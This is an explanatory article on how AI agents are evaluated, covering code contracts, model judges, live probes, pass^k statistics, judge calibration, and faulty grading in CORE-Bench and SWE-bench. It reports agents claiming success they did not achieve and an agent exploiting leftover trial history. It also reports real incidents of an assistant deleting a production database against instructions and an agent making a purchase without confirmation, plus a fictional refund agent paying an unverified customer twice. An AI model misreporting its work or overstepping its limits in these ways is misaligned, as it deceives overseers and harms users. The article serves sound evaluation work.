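# How AI agents are evaluated: contracts, model judges, live probes and the grading of outcomes

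## What an evaluation of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model and surrounding software that together call tools over several steps to carry out a task. The tools might search a flight database, edit a file or issue a refund. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can change payment records and move money, so companies test agents before release, and many continue testing them afterwards. Practitioners call such a test an evaluation, or "eval".

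Testing a single answer is fairly simple. The tester sends a prompt, the model returns a response, and a rule or a reader scores it. Agents are harder to test. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record at its third step, every later step builds on the mistake. Several routes may lead to equally good results, so there may be no single reference answer to compare with. The result that matters is often in a database or a file system rather than in the agent's text. An agent given the same request twice may also succeed once and fail once.

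### The parts of a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic engineers, provides useful names for the parts of an evaluation. A task is one test case, with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at the task. The transcript (also called a trace or trajectory) is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is a failure if the airline's database holds no reservation.

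Differences between what an agent reports and what it achieves are common enough to matter. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 coding-agent transcripts covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted an answer in every trial, but an external check found that it had resolved only 44% of the tasks. Jarmak also cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed to have improved its work in all 54 cycles of a loop, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. These results don't establish a general failure rate for agents, but they are good reasons to exclude an agent's own report from the evidence.

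A grader is the code, model or person that scores a trial. A task can have several graders. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks and graders that a team runs together.

The word "harness" has two meanings. An agent harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, passing it inputs, executing its tool calls and returning the results. An evaluation harness runs the tests and collects the scores, and it should start each trial from a clean environment because anything left over from one trial can help or hurt the agent in the next. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

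A test score measures the model and its agent harness together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same model, Devstral-2, in two agent harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with solutions graded by automated tests. The model solved an average of 63.5% of the issues in one harness and 34.9% in the other.

### Contracts, judges and live probes

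Teams usually check agents in layers, on the theory that one layer will catch some of what another lets through.

A contract is a requirement that code can check with the same answer every time, such as that the reply has a valid format, the refund stays under the permitted amount, or the reservation exists. In *ContractBench* (2026), agents have to use data from a server before it expires and pass it on unaltered. The checking code reads the server's log of requests, compares the times and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. Contracts are fast and inexpensive to run, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026), the test inventory for one production agent has 43 cases on classifying the intent of a user's message, six on a blocklist of allergens, and none on the agent's memory or its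 choice of tool. A careless contract can also pass empty work, as in Jarmak's example of a test runner that reports success after finding no tests to run.

A judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or transcript, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Judges can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. They cost more than code, and their verdicts can change when they score the same material again. Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide. Some teams use a cross-family judge, which comes from a different model family than the model it scores. For example, a Claude model might score a Gemini model.

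A live probe is a test task with a known right result, run on a schedule against the deployed system. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter in Google's book on running large software services, explains why a request that passed before release is worth repeating in production. The release test probably used a fake version of the database or some other component, and the real components change on their own schedules, so nobody has tested the combination now serving users. Google separates out requests that are unsafe to replay on a live system, such as a refund probe that might move real money.

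*PRISM* (2026), a system for testing and repairing the prompts of business chatbots, re-runs its full test suite against the deployed prompt every day, so a change in behaviour should show up within 24 hours. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports the kind of change that daily testing might catch. A database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single changed result.

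Live probes and the monitoring of real users' traffic both run on a schedule and evaluate the deployed system, but only probes have known answers. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a typical monitor, which samples records of the agent's recent activity about every ten minutes and scores them. The requests come from users, and nobody has specified the right results in advance, so the score depends on a judge or an indirect sign such as an error count. Probes cover only the situations their designers imagined, while monitoring can reveal problems in other situations, though only after a user has encountered them.

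### The same test, different results

An agent's score can vary so much between runs that conclusions drawn from a single run may be wrong. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but does not remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their configurations ten times over all 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness from a model's choice of words, did not help, because rounding in parallel computation and the way servers batch requests still produce differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then pursues a different solution.

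Two measures describe this variation. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k trials succeed. Take an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials at some task, and give it three independent trials:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
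- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Testers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate both measures from recorded trials. If c of a task's n trials succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With six successes in eight trials, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. The tester then averages the estimates over tasks.

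That order of operations matters because tasks differ in difficulty. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of them in all five attempts and about 88% at least once. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so the agent solves some tasks fairly dependably and almost never solves others. Raising its average score to the fifth power would have greatly underestimated the share of tasks it solved every time.

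Which measure to use depends on whether someone will catch the agent's failures. If a programmer will review several proposed fixes and keep one, pass@k is a fair measure of the agent's usefulness. An agent that deals with customers unattended needs a high pass^k. The two measures can give very different results. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test on planning and optimisation problems, one agent solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only one of them all three times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task and found that consistency between runs remained low for all of them, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

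### Capability suites and regression suites

A capability suite measures what an agent can do. It should start with a low pass rate, since a suite that the agent already passes cannot show improvement. However, Anthropic warns that with current models, a pass rate of zero over many trials usually means the task is broken.

A regression suite tests whether the agent can still do what it used to do, and its pass rate should stay near 100%. Tasks move from the first kind of suite to this one as agents master them. Teams re-run a regression suite whenever something changes. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the model version, the prompt templates, the method of retrieving documents and the documents themselves among the possible changes. The suite can start small. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and Jarmak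 suggests five to ten drawn from finished work.

A success rate "near 100%" must be interpreted with the variation between runs in mind. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent succeeds at each with a probability of 99%, the chance that it passes them all is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Roughly two runs in five will therefore show at least one failure even if the agent has not got worse. A team that blocks a release after any failure will often be reacting to chance, but ignoring single failures will sometimes let a real fault through. Jarmak advises teams to set the release rule before seeing the results and to compare the new version with the old one on identical tasks.

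### Grading the graders

A grader can also make mistakes, either by missing faulty runs or by flagging correct ones. Its recall is the share of faulty runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs it flags. In an example from Jarmak, a grader flags 32 of 40 defective items, for a recall of 80%, and 12 of 80 sound ones, for a false-alarm rate of 15%.

A grader with those figures raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If only 20 of every 1,000 live items were defective, it would flag 16 of them along with 147 of the 980 sound items, so nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. Rarity also hides poor recall, because a grader that approves everything would be right 98% of the time. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* mentions a companion study of the same production agent in which a live judge reported a 0% failure rate on a batch of 100 rounds where human reviewers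 found 23 defects.

For the same reason, the percentage of cases on which a judge and a human agree can mislead. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 items as follows.

| | Second rater: pass | Second rater: fail |
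|---|---|---|
| First rater: pass | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: fail | 5 | 5 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "pass" 90% of the time, so chance would produce an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, which most people would call moderate. If the raters had split their labels evenly between pass and fail, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Because kappa depends on the mix of labels, kappas from different samples are not directly comparable, and no single threshold separates good judges from bad ones. If both raters pass everything, kappa is undefined because their labels don't vary. A high kappa shows only that two raters agree, and they may share the same mistake.

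### What remains in dispute

The vocabulary is fairly settled, but it is less clear how far to rely on a passing result. The first uncertainty is what each layer of the evaluation misses and whether another layer catches it. A team that uses a model judge to save human labour also needs to know when it can trust the verdicts without redoing the work.

Evaluators also disagree about what to grade. Anthropic finds that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks. But some rules concern the steps themselves. For example, an agent may be required to verify a customer's identity before it pays a refund, and the payment record may look the same whether or not it did.

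Finally, test scores may not predict how an agent behaves in live use. Rabanser and colleagues point to two agents that had looked capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

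## A refund agent tested by contracts, a judge and live probes

Anthropic's guide includes a sample task in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the results of its policy lookup. Code checks that the ticket ends as "resolved" and the refund as "processed". It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns.

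Anthropic gives only this outline. The details below are fictional, including the customer, the two runs, the wording of the contracts and rubric, the probe, and any figure without a named source. Dana Ruiz bought a $64 kettle that arrived cracked, and she wants her money back. The shop's policy is to refund damaged goods within ten working days.

### Six contracts

The term "contract" comes from software engineering. In Bertrand Meyer's "Design by Contract", a programmer states what must hold before a piece of code runs, after it finishes, and throughout. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts this to agents. The agent needs certain evidence and authority before it acts, it may reach any of a class of acceptable outcomes, and software outside the model enforces the prohibitions. Song's contracts also cover qualities that need a judge, but code alone can check these six:

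1. Every refund call names an existing order by this customer and a positive amount in the right currency.
2. No refund call exceeds $100 or the price paid.
3. A successful identity check on this customer comes before any refund call.
4. At the end, the database holds exactly one refund for the order, for $64 and with the status "processed", and the ticket's status is "resolved".
5. A confirmation message follows the refund.
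6. The agent finishes within ten turns.

In Run A, the agent reads the policy, verifies Ruiz by her email address and postcode, refunds $64, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. In Run B, the postcode is wrong and the identity tool returns "no match", but the agent carries on. Its first refund call times out, so it tries again, and both payments go through. It then sends a courteous message about "your $64 refund" and closes the ticket.

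| Contract | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid arguments | pass | pass |
| 2. Amount within limits | pass | pass (two calls of $64 each) |
| 3. Identity before money | pass | **fail** (no successful check) |
| 4. Final records | pass | **fail** (two refunds) |
| 5. Confirmation | pass | pass |
| 6. Ten turns | pass | pass |

The exact wording of a contract determines which failures it catches. Anthropic's sample requires a call to the identity tool but doesn't specify the result or when the call must happen. The agent in Run B did call the tool, so it meets that requirement. Contract 2 checks each refund call separately, so it misses the $128 total. Only the words "exactly one" in contract 4 expose the double payment.

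Contracts 3 and 5 concern the order of events, and code can monitor them while the agent is still working. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines contracts over the sequence of tool calls and marks each contract as idle, active or failed. An event such as a refund request can create an obligation during the run. Under this scheme, contract 5 becomes active when the refund goes through and idle again when the confirmation goes out. If the run ends before that confirmation, the agent has broken the contract. For contract 3, the payment software should block an unverified refund call as well as record it, because a later identity check can't undo a payment to the wrong person.

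Song also warns against treating a failed lookup as a negative answer. If the refund database doesn't respond, there may still be a refund, so contract 4 needs a third possible result, "indeterminate". The agent can face the same problem. If the policy service is down, the agent may be right to pay nothing and pass the ticket to a person. A test of that situation needs a different required end state, or it will fail an agent that was right to withhold the refund.

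### A judge with three questions

The contracts don't check whether Ruiz received a considerate and accurate reply. For that, the shop gives a judge the transcript and three questions:

1. Did the agent acknowledge the customer's frustration in a way that fits her complaint?
2. Did the agent explain how much money she will receive and what happens next?
3. Does every statement about the refund policy agree with a policy lookup in the transcript?

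The judge answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each question and quotes the words on which the answer rests.

Run A passed every contract, but the agent told Ruiz her money would arrive "within five working days" when the policy lookup had returned ten. The judge answers "no" to the third question and quotes both passages. A person can check that verdict in seconds, and code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the transcript. Neither the quotation nor the code check proves that the judge understood the passages. Still, a practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found examples of strengths and weaknesses more useful than numerical scores from a model.

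Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. Each judge gives a yes-or-no verdict with its reasoning, and a separate set of Boolean rules combines the verdicts, so the team can redefine a metric without rewriting the judges. All the judges take their business facts from one versioned store, because two judges with different copies of a refund policy could disagree about the same reply even if neither made a mistake. The rules also separate the agent's failures from gaps in the business's data, such as a missing policy on cracked kettles, which a better model wouldn't fix.

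The team also has to decide how to count "unknown" verdicts. Song counts them as failures when the rule concerns safety or when the agent should have declined to act. For questions of quality, Song leaves them out of the denominator and reports them separately. Suppose the judge answers "yes" for 85 of 100 runs, "no" for five and "unknown" for ten. The pass rate is 94% without the unknowns and 85% if they count as failures. If the judge starts to answer "unknown" more often, the first figure could stay steady while covering fewer runs, so the team should also track the share of unknowns.

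### Calibration on runs labelled by people

Before relying on the judge's answers to the third question, the shop needs to know how often they are wrong. Two people who know the policy answer the question for 200 recorded runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settle their disagreements. (According to Song, persistent disagreement between experts usually means the rule is ambiguous.) They find 40 runs that misstate the policy and 160 that don't. The judge flags 34 of the 40 faulty runs and 16 of the 160 correct ones, so its recall is 85% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

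Luo and Gao subtract the second figure from the first and call the result the net detection rate, here 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. If p is the true share of faulty runs, the share that the judge flags is, on average:

flagged share = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × p

If the true share rises from 5% to 15%, the flagged share rises from 13.75% to 21.25%, so an increase of ten percentage points looks like one of 7.5. The shop can also use the formula in reverse. If the judge flags 16% of live runs, the estimated share of faulty runs is (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 8%. This works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, so Luo and Gao advise measuring them again after changes to the product, the traffic, the guidelines or the judge.

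Forty faulty runs is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall is wide, from about 71% to 93%. If faults are rare in ordinary traffic, the shop will have to search for more of them or label thousands of runs. It also needs fresh runs after revising the rubric, because a judge tuned on these 200 will probably look better on them than on new ones. Song keeps a protected set of cases for this purpose and replaces any case that someone inspects while debugging.

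Meta's experience shows what can happen without such measurements. Meta had used one panel of judges in production for more than a year before anyone compared its output with an audit of live traffic. Reviewers had found the panel useful as an aid, and the metrics for its components had looked acceptable, but its net detection rate on failures of the agent's own capability was −0.022, no better than chance. Later audits put the rate at 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.55. Guidelines, judges and reviewer training all changed over the same period, so it is hard to tell what helped most.

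The human reviewers also made mistakes. Luo and Gao measured how accurately people and the judge could tell whether one agent had completed its task. People alone were right 67.9% of the time, the judge alone 75.6%, and the two together 82.1%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the figures are a good reason to audit the human labels as well.

### A live refund on a test account

The tests so far use recorded runs or a copy of the shop's systems. The live probe sends a real request through the deployed agent:

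1. A scheduled program logs in to a test account and clears anything that an earlier probe left behind.
2. It buys a $5 item with a company card.
3. It tells the agent that the item arrived broken, and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.
4. It reads the refund and ticket records and applies the six contracts, with $5 as the required amount.
5. It reverses the refund, closes the order and checks that the balances are correct.

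*Synthetic Monitoring* (2017) describes a similar test that ran every five minutes in production on an online car marketplace and added two cars to a user's favourites. The test cleared the account at the start of each run, and a marker on its requests kept them out of the site's analytics. Because every run used the same account, two tests couldn't run at once. For background work, the article suggests feeding in an artificial transaction and checking the final state, such as a database entry, which is roughly what the refund probe does.

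O'Reilly's *Configuring Synthetic Tests* recommends a dummy account that can place orders without affecting the real world. This is harder with refunds, which move real money. The shop should keep the amounts small, cap the account's daily refunds and stop the schedule if a reversal fails. Otherwise, an hourly $5 probe with a broken reversal step would cost the shop $120 a day. The shop should also hide the test marker from the agent, because a model might treat a customer differently if her email address begins with "probe".

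A probe can fail for reasons other than the agent, such as a payment service outage, so someone has to read the transcript to find the cause. A pass is also limited evidence, since this probe covers only a cooperative customer with one simple complaint. According to an article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, test suites used before release are generally much more comprehensive than the monitors that run afterwards.

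### How long a decline takes to show

Suppose a long record shows that the probe passes 95% of the time, and the true rate then falls to 85%. The shop wants a false alarm in no more than 5% of tests when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall. In statistical terms, this is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual normal approximation gives the number of runs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85)]² ≈ 43.4

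So the shop needs about 44 runs. The approximation is slightly off at this size because failures come in whole numbers. If five failures trigger an alarm, the exact chances are 7% for a false alarm and 81% for detecting the fall. Raising the threshold to six failures lowers those chances to 2% and 66%.

The delay depends on how often the probe runs and how large the fall is:

| Pass rate falls from 95% to | Runs needed | One run a day | One run an hour | One run every five minutes |
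|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44 | 6 weeks | 1.8 days | 3.7 hours |
| 90% | 150 | 5 months | 6 days | 12.5 hours |
| 93% | 822 | 2.3 years | 34 days | 2.9 days |

A daily probe is therefore poor at detecting anything short of a serious breakdown. It does catch a complete failure quickly, because an agent that normally passes 95% of the time has only a 0.25% chance of failing two given runs in a row.

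Even these delays are somewhat optimistic. A batch that began before the decline will mix runs from before and after it, and the first full batch will miss about one decline in five. The calculation also treats the 95% as known. If the shop has only an earlier batch of the same size for comparison, it needs about 111 runs in each.

Running the probe every five minutes works only if the runs are independent. If the payment service is down for an hour, twelve probes in a row will fail for the same reason. Re-examining the latest 44 runs after every probe also creates many chances for a false alarm, so the shop would need a stricter threshold.

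### When each layer runs and how the scores combine

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first and most often. For every code change, the shop can use prepared model responses to test the software around the model, for example to check that the payment software blocks a refund of $101. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* reports that a full suite of such tests for a production agent used no model tokens and cost less than a single live episode. But prepared responses can't show whether the model has become more likely to ignore a failed identity check, so the shop also has to run the agent.

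Song's method runs the agent on 5–15% of the test cases, always including the safety cases, before developers merge a change. The tests use the production model, since a cheaper one might follow instructions differently. Stand-ins for the policy and refund services return responses based on the content of each call. If the responses were recorded in a fixed sequence, an agent that harmlessly looked up the order before the policy would receive the wrong data and fail. The full suite runs later, followed by a comparison of the old and new versions on the protected cases.

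After that, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and rolling it back if the results get worse. An hourly probe runs at most 48 times in that period, just enough to notice a fall in its success rate from 95% to 85%. The shop would also have to direct the probes to the new version, because if they were assigned at random like other traffic, only two to five of the 48 would reach it.

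Suppose an agent run costs 20 cents and the three judge verdicts add 3 cents. Fifty tasks with five trials each then cost $57.50. An hourly probe without a judge costs $4.80 a day, and one every five minutes costs $57.60 a day. Human time is likely to be the larger expense. If labelling takes three minutes a run, two people who each label all 200 calibration runs need 20 hours in total.

The shop must then turn nine results per run into one decision. Anthropic describes three ways to do this: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. Run B satisfies four of the six contracts, and its polite, clear message could earn "yes" on all three judge questions. With equal weights, it would then score seven out of nine, or 78%, and pass a 75% threshold even though the agent paid an unverified person twice. If every check must pass, Run A fails too, because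 of the wrong delivery time. A mixed rule that requires all six contracts and any two of the judge's questions would pass Run A and fail Run B. A shop that worries about false promises could also require a "yes" on the third question.

Requiring every check to pass also increases false alarms. If each of the three judge questions wrongly fails 10% of correct runs, and the errors are independent, 27% of correct runs will fail at least one question. Song accepts a strict rule for individual runs and also sets a separate pass requirement for each scenario, because an average can hide a serious decline, as when overall accuracy rises from 86% to 91% while results on a compliance rule get 4% worse. Anthropic recommends partial credit, since an agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful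 for tracking progress during development, but it seems a poor basis for deciding whether to release an agent that handles money.

### Whether the layers catch one another's misses

Anthropic compares the layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. The layers work better together when their holes, the failures each one misses, don't line up.

Suppose contracts miss 30% of faults, the judge misses 20% and live probes miss 50%. If the misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%, of faults escape all three. If they aren't independent, the combined rate can be anywhere from zero to 20%. It is 20% if contracts and probes both miss every fault that the judge misses, in which case they add nothing to the judge. It is zero if each of those faults is caught by at least one of them.

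Suppose 10% of faults are invisible to every layer. The combined miss rate then can't fall below 10%, however many runs the shop tests. If misses are independent among the remaining faults, and each layer's overall miss rate stays the same, the combined rate is about 11%. A judge that caught every visible fault would lower that rate by only about one percentage point.

For example, suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, but nobody updates the policy database. The agent looks up the old rule and refunds a kettle bought 45 days ago. The contracts pass because the amount and records are right. The judge passes the reply because it matches the policy lookup. The probe passes because it returns an item bought that day. The customer is unlikely to complain about receiving money, so the error may go unnoticed until an accountant finds it.

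Research on panels of judges gives some idea of how far real errors can be from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member.

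Choosing judges from different model families makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, though in this case the panel did outperform every individual judge.

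These figures don't transfer directly to the refund agent. A contract that counts database records uses different evidence from a judge that reads a transcript, so their errors should overlap less than those of two judges. But the same people may have written the contracts, the rubric and the probe from the same incomplete requirements. Song warns that simulators and graders can share blind spots and recommends confirming any simulated improvement on a small part of live traffic. In a small example from *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, the developers restored two real faults from their agent's history, and the code-only tests covered neither.

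The shop could measure how much the layers' misses overlap by collecting 100 of its own faulty runs, applying every layer to each and counting how many escape all of them. Three would be consistent with independent misses, while eleven would suggest that the layers tend to miss the same faults. The count will probably be too low, because the collection includes only faults that somebody noticed. Faults found through complaints, accounts or random human review are especially valuable because the automated layers played no part in finding them.

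### How many teams use these methods

Many teams still seem to depend on people to evaluate their agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use, but only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. About 39% combined a judge with human review. With so few answers, each figure has a margin of error of more than 15 percentage points, so the gap between judges and rules could easily be due to chance.

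LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses in late 2025, found a similar balance between human review, reported by 59.8%, and model judges, reported by 53.3%. About 52% of organisations ran tests on prepared tasks, and 37% evaluated agents online. Among those with agents in production, 45% evaluated them online and 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and its respondents may be more interested in the subject than most. The survey has no separate figure for live probes.

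In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a judge also used human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a judge can be confident and wrong, particularly about a fault it cannot detect.

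## CORE-Bench and correct work failed by faulty checks

The firmest verdicts in the refund shop came from code, but people write that code, and a mistake in it can fail an agent that did the work correctly. A well-documented case is CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's own code and data. The agent installs the software, runs it and answers questions about the output, and a program compares the answers with stored values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% when its results first came out in late 2025 and 95% about a week later.

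### A new harness and nine faulty tasks

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Princeton group that runs the benchmark, explains the jump. The group had used a standard agent harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, tried Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and told the group that the score was much higher and that some of the grading was wrong. The group spent three days checking and agreed on both points.

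Using Claude Code as the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, and repairs to the grading then raised it to 95%. The harness accounts for 36 points of the 53-point rise and the grading for 17. Anthropic's guide mentions both causes but gives only the 42% and 95% figures, so a reader could easily credit the whole rise to better grading.

Anthropic describes the new harness as less constrained. That may be why Opus 4.5 did better, but the change didn't help every model. These are the scores before the grading repairs, from the group's account and from *Claude Code*, a page on its leaderboard:

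| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The group isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Neither idea explains why Sonnet 4 gained 14 points while Opus 4.1, a later model, lost nine.

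The grading faults affected nine tasks. When the group built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs, the usual formula is:

accepted range = mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If s is 0.01, an answer can be off by 0.05 and still pass. But some papers' code gives exactly the same result each time, so s is zero and only the stored number passes. That is probably how an answer of 96.12 came to fail against an expected 96.124991…, the example in Anthropic's guide. The most predictable results ended up with the strictest checks.

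Other tasks had instructions that could reasonably be read in more than one way, and the check accepted only one reading. Anthropic also mentions tasks with random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. The group read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks and marked them all correct. It dropped a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

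Nobody had noticed these faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark came out, and a bad check makes no difference on a task that every agent fails. By the time Opus 4.5 reached 78%, most of its remaining failures were caused by faults in the benchmark, and after the repairs it failed only two tasks. The hand-checking concentrated on tasks that the agent had failed, though, and reviewing failures can only raise a score, so any undeserved passes would remain.

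Anthropic gives another example from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The instructions for several of its tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. An agent that stopped at the target therefore failed, while one that ignored the instruction and kept going could pass. In a general revision of the suite, METR (2026) removed 15 of 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the suite in total, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

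### SWE-bench Verified: good patches that fail

The tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues, pass some wrong patches and fail some correct ones. Each task comes from a bug or request that developers dealt with years ago. The agent sees the issue and the old code and writes a patch. Hidden tests, taken from the developers' fix, then check that the patch solves the issue and breaks nothing else. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not other possible fixes.

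OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

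Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI picked because a model often failed them, not to the whole benchmark. Even so, if the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Contamination makes unfair tests worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. GPT-5.2 had memorized it from a later version of the software, so passing a task like that mostly measures memory.

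OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The best models were scoring 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models with that score must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. They could be doing so through memory, lucky guesses or tests that accept incomplete work. The two reviews found such weak tests in 4.1% and 9.4% of the tasks. The true share of tasks with weak tests could be higher, since both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

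### SWE-bench Verified: bad patches that pass

OpenAI criticizes SWE-bench Verified mainly for failing correct work. The largest body of evidence for the opposite error, accepting incorrect work, comes from *SWE-ABS* by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026). They collected 11,041 patches by the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and ran them against stronger tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

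One task asks for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the developers' fix first converts the password to text. The original test used only a text password, so twenty-five patches passed without the conversion. All of them failed when the new test used a number as the password.

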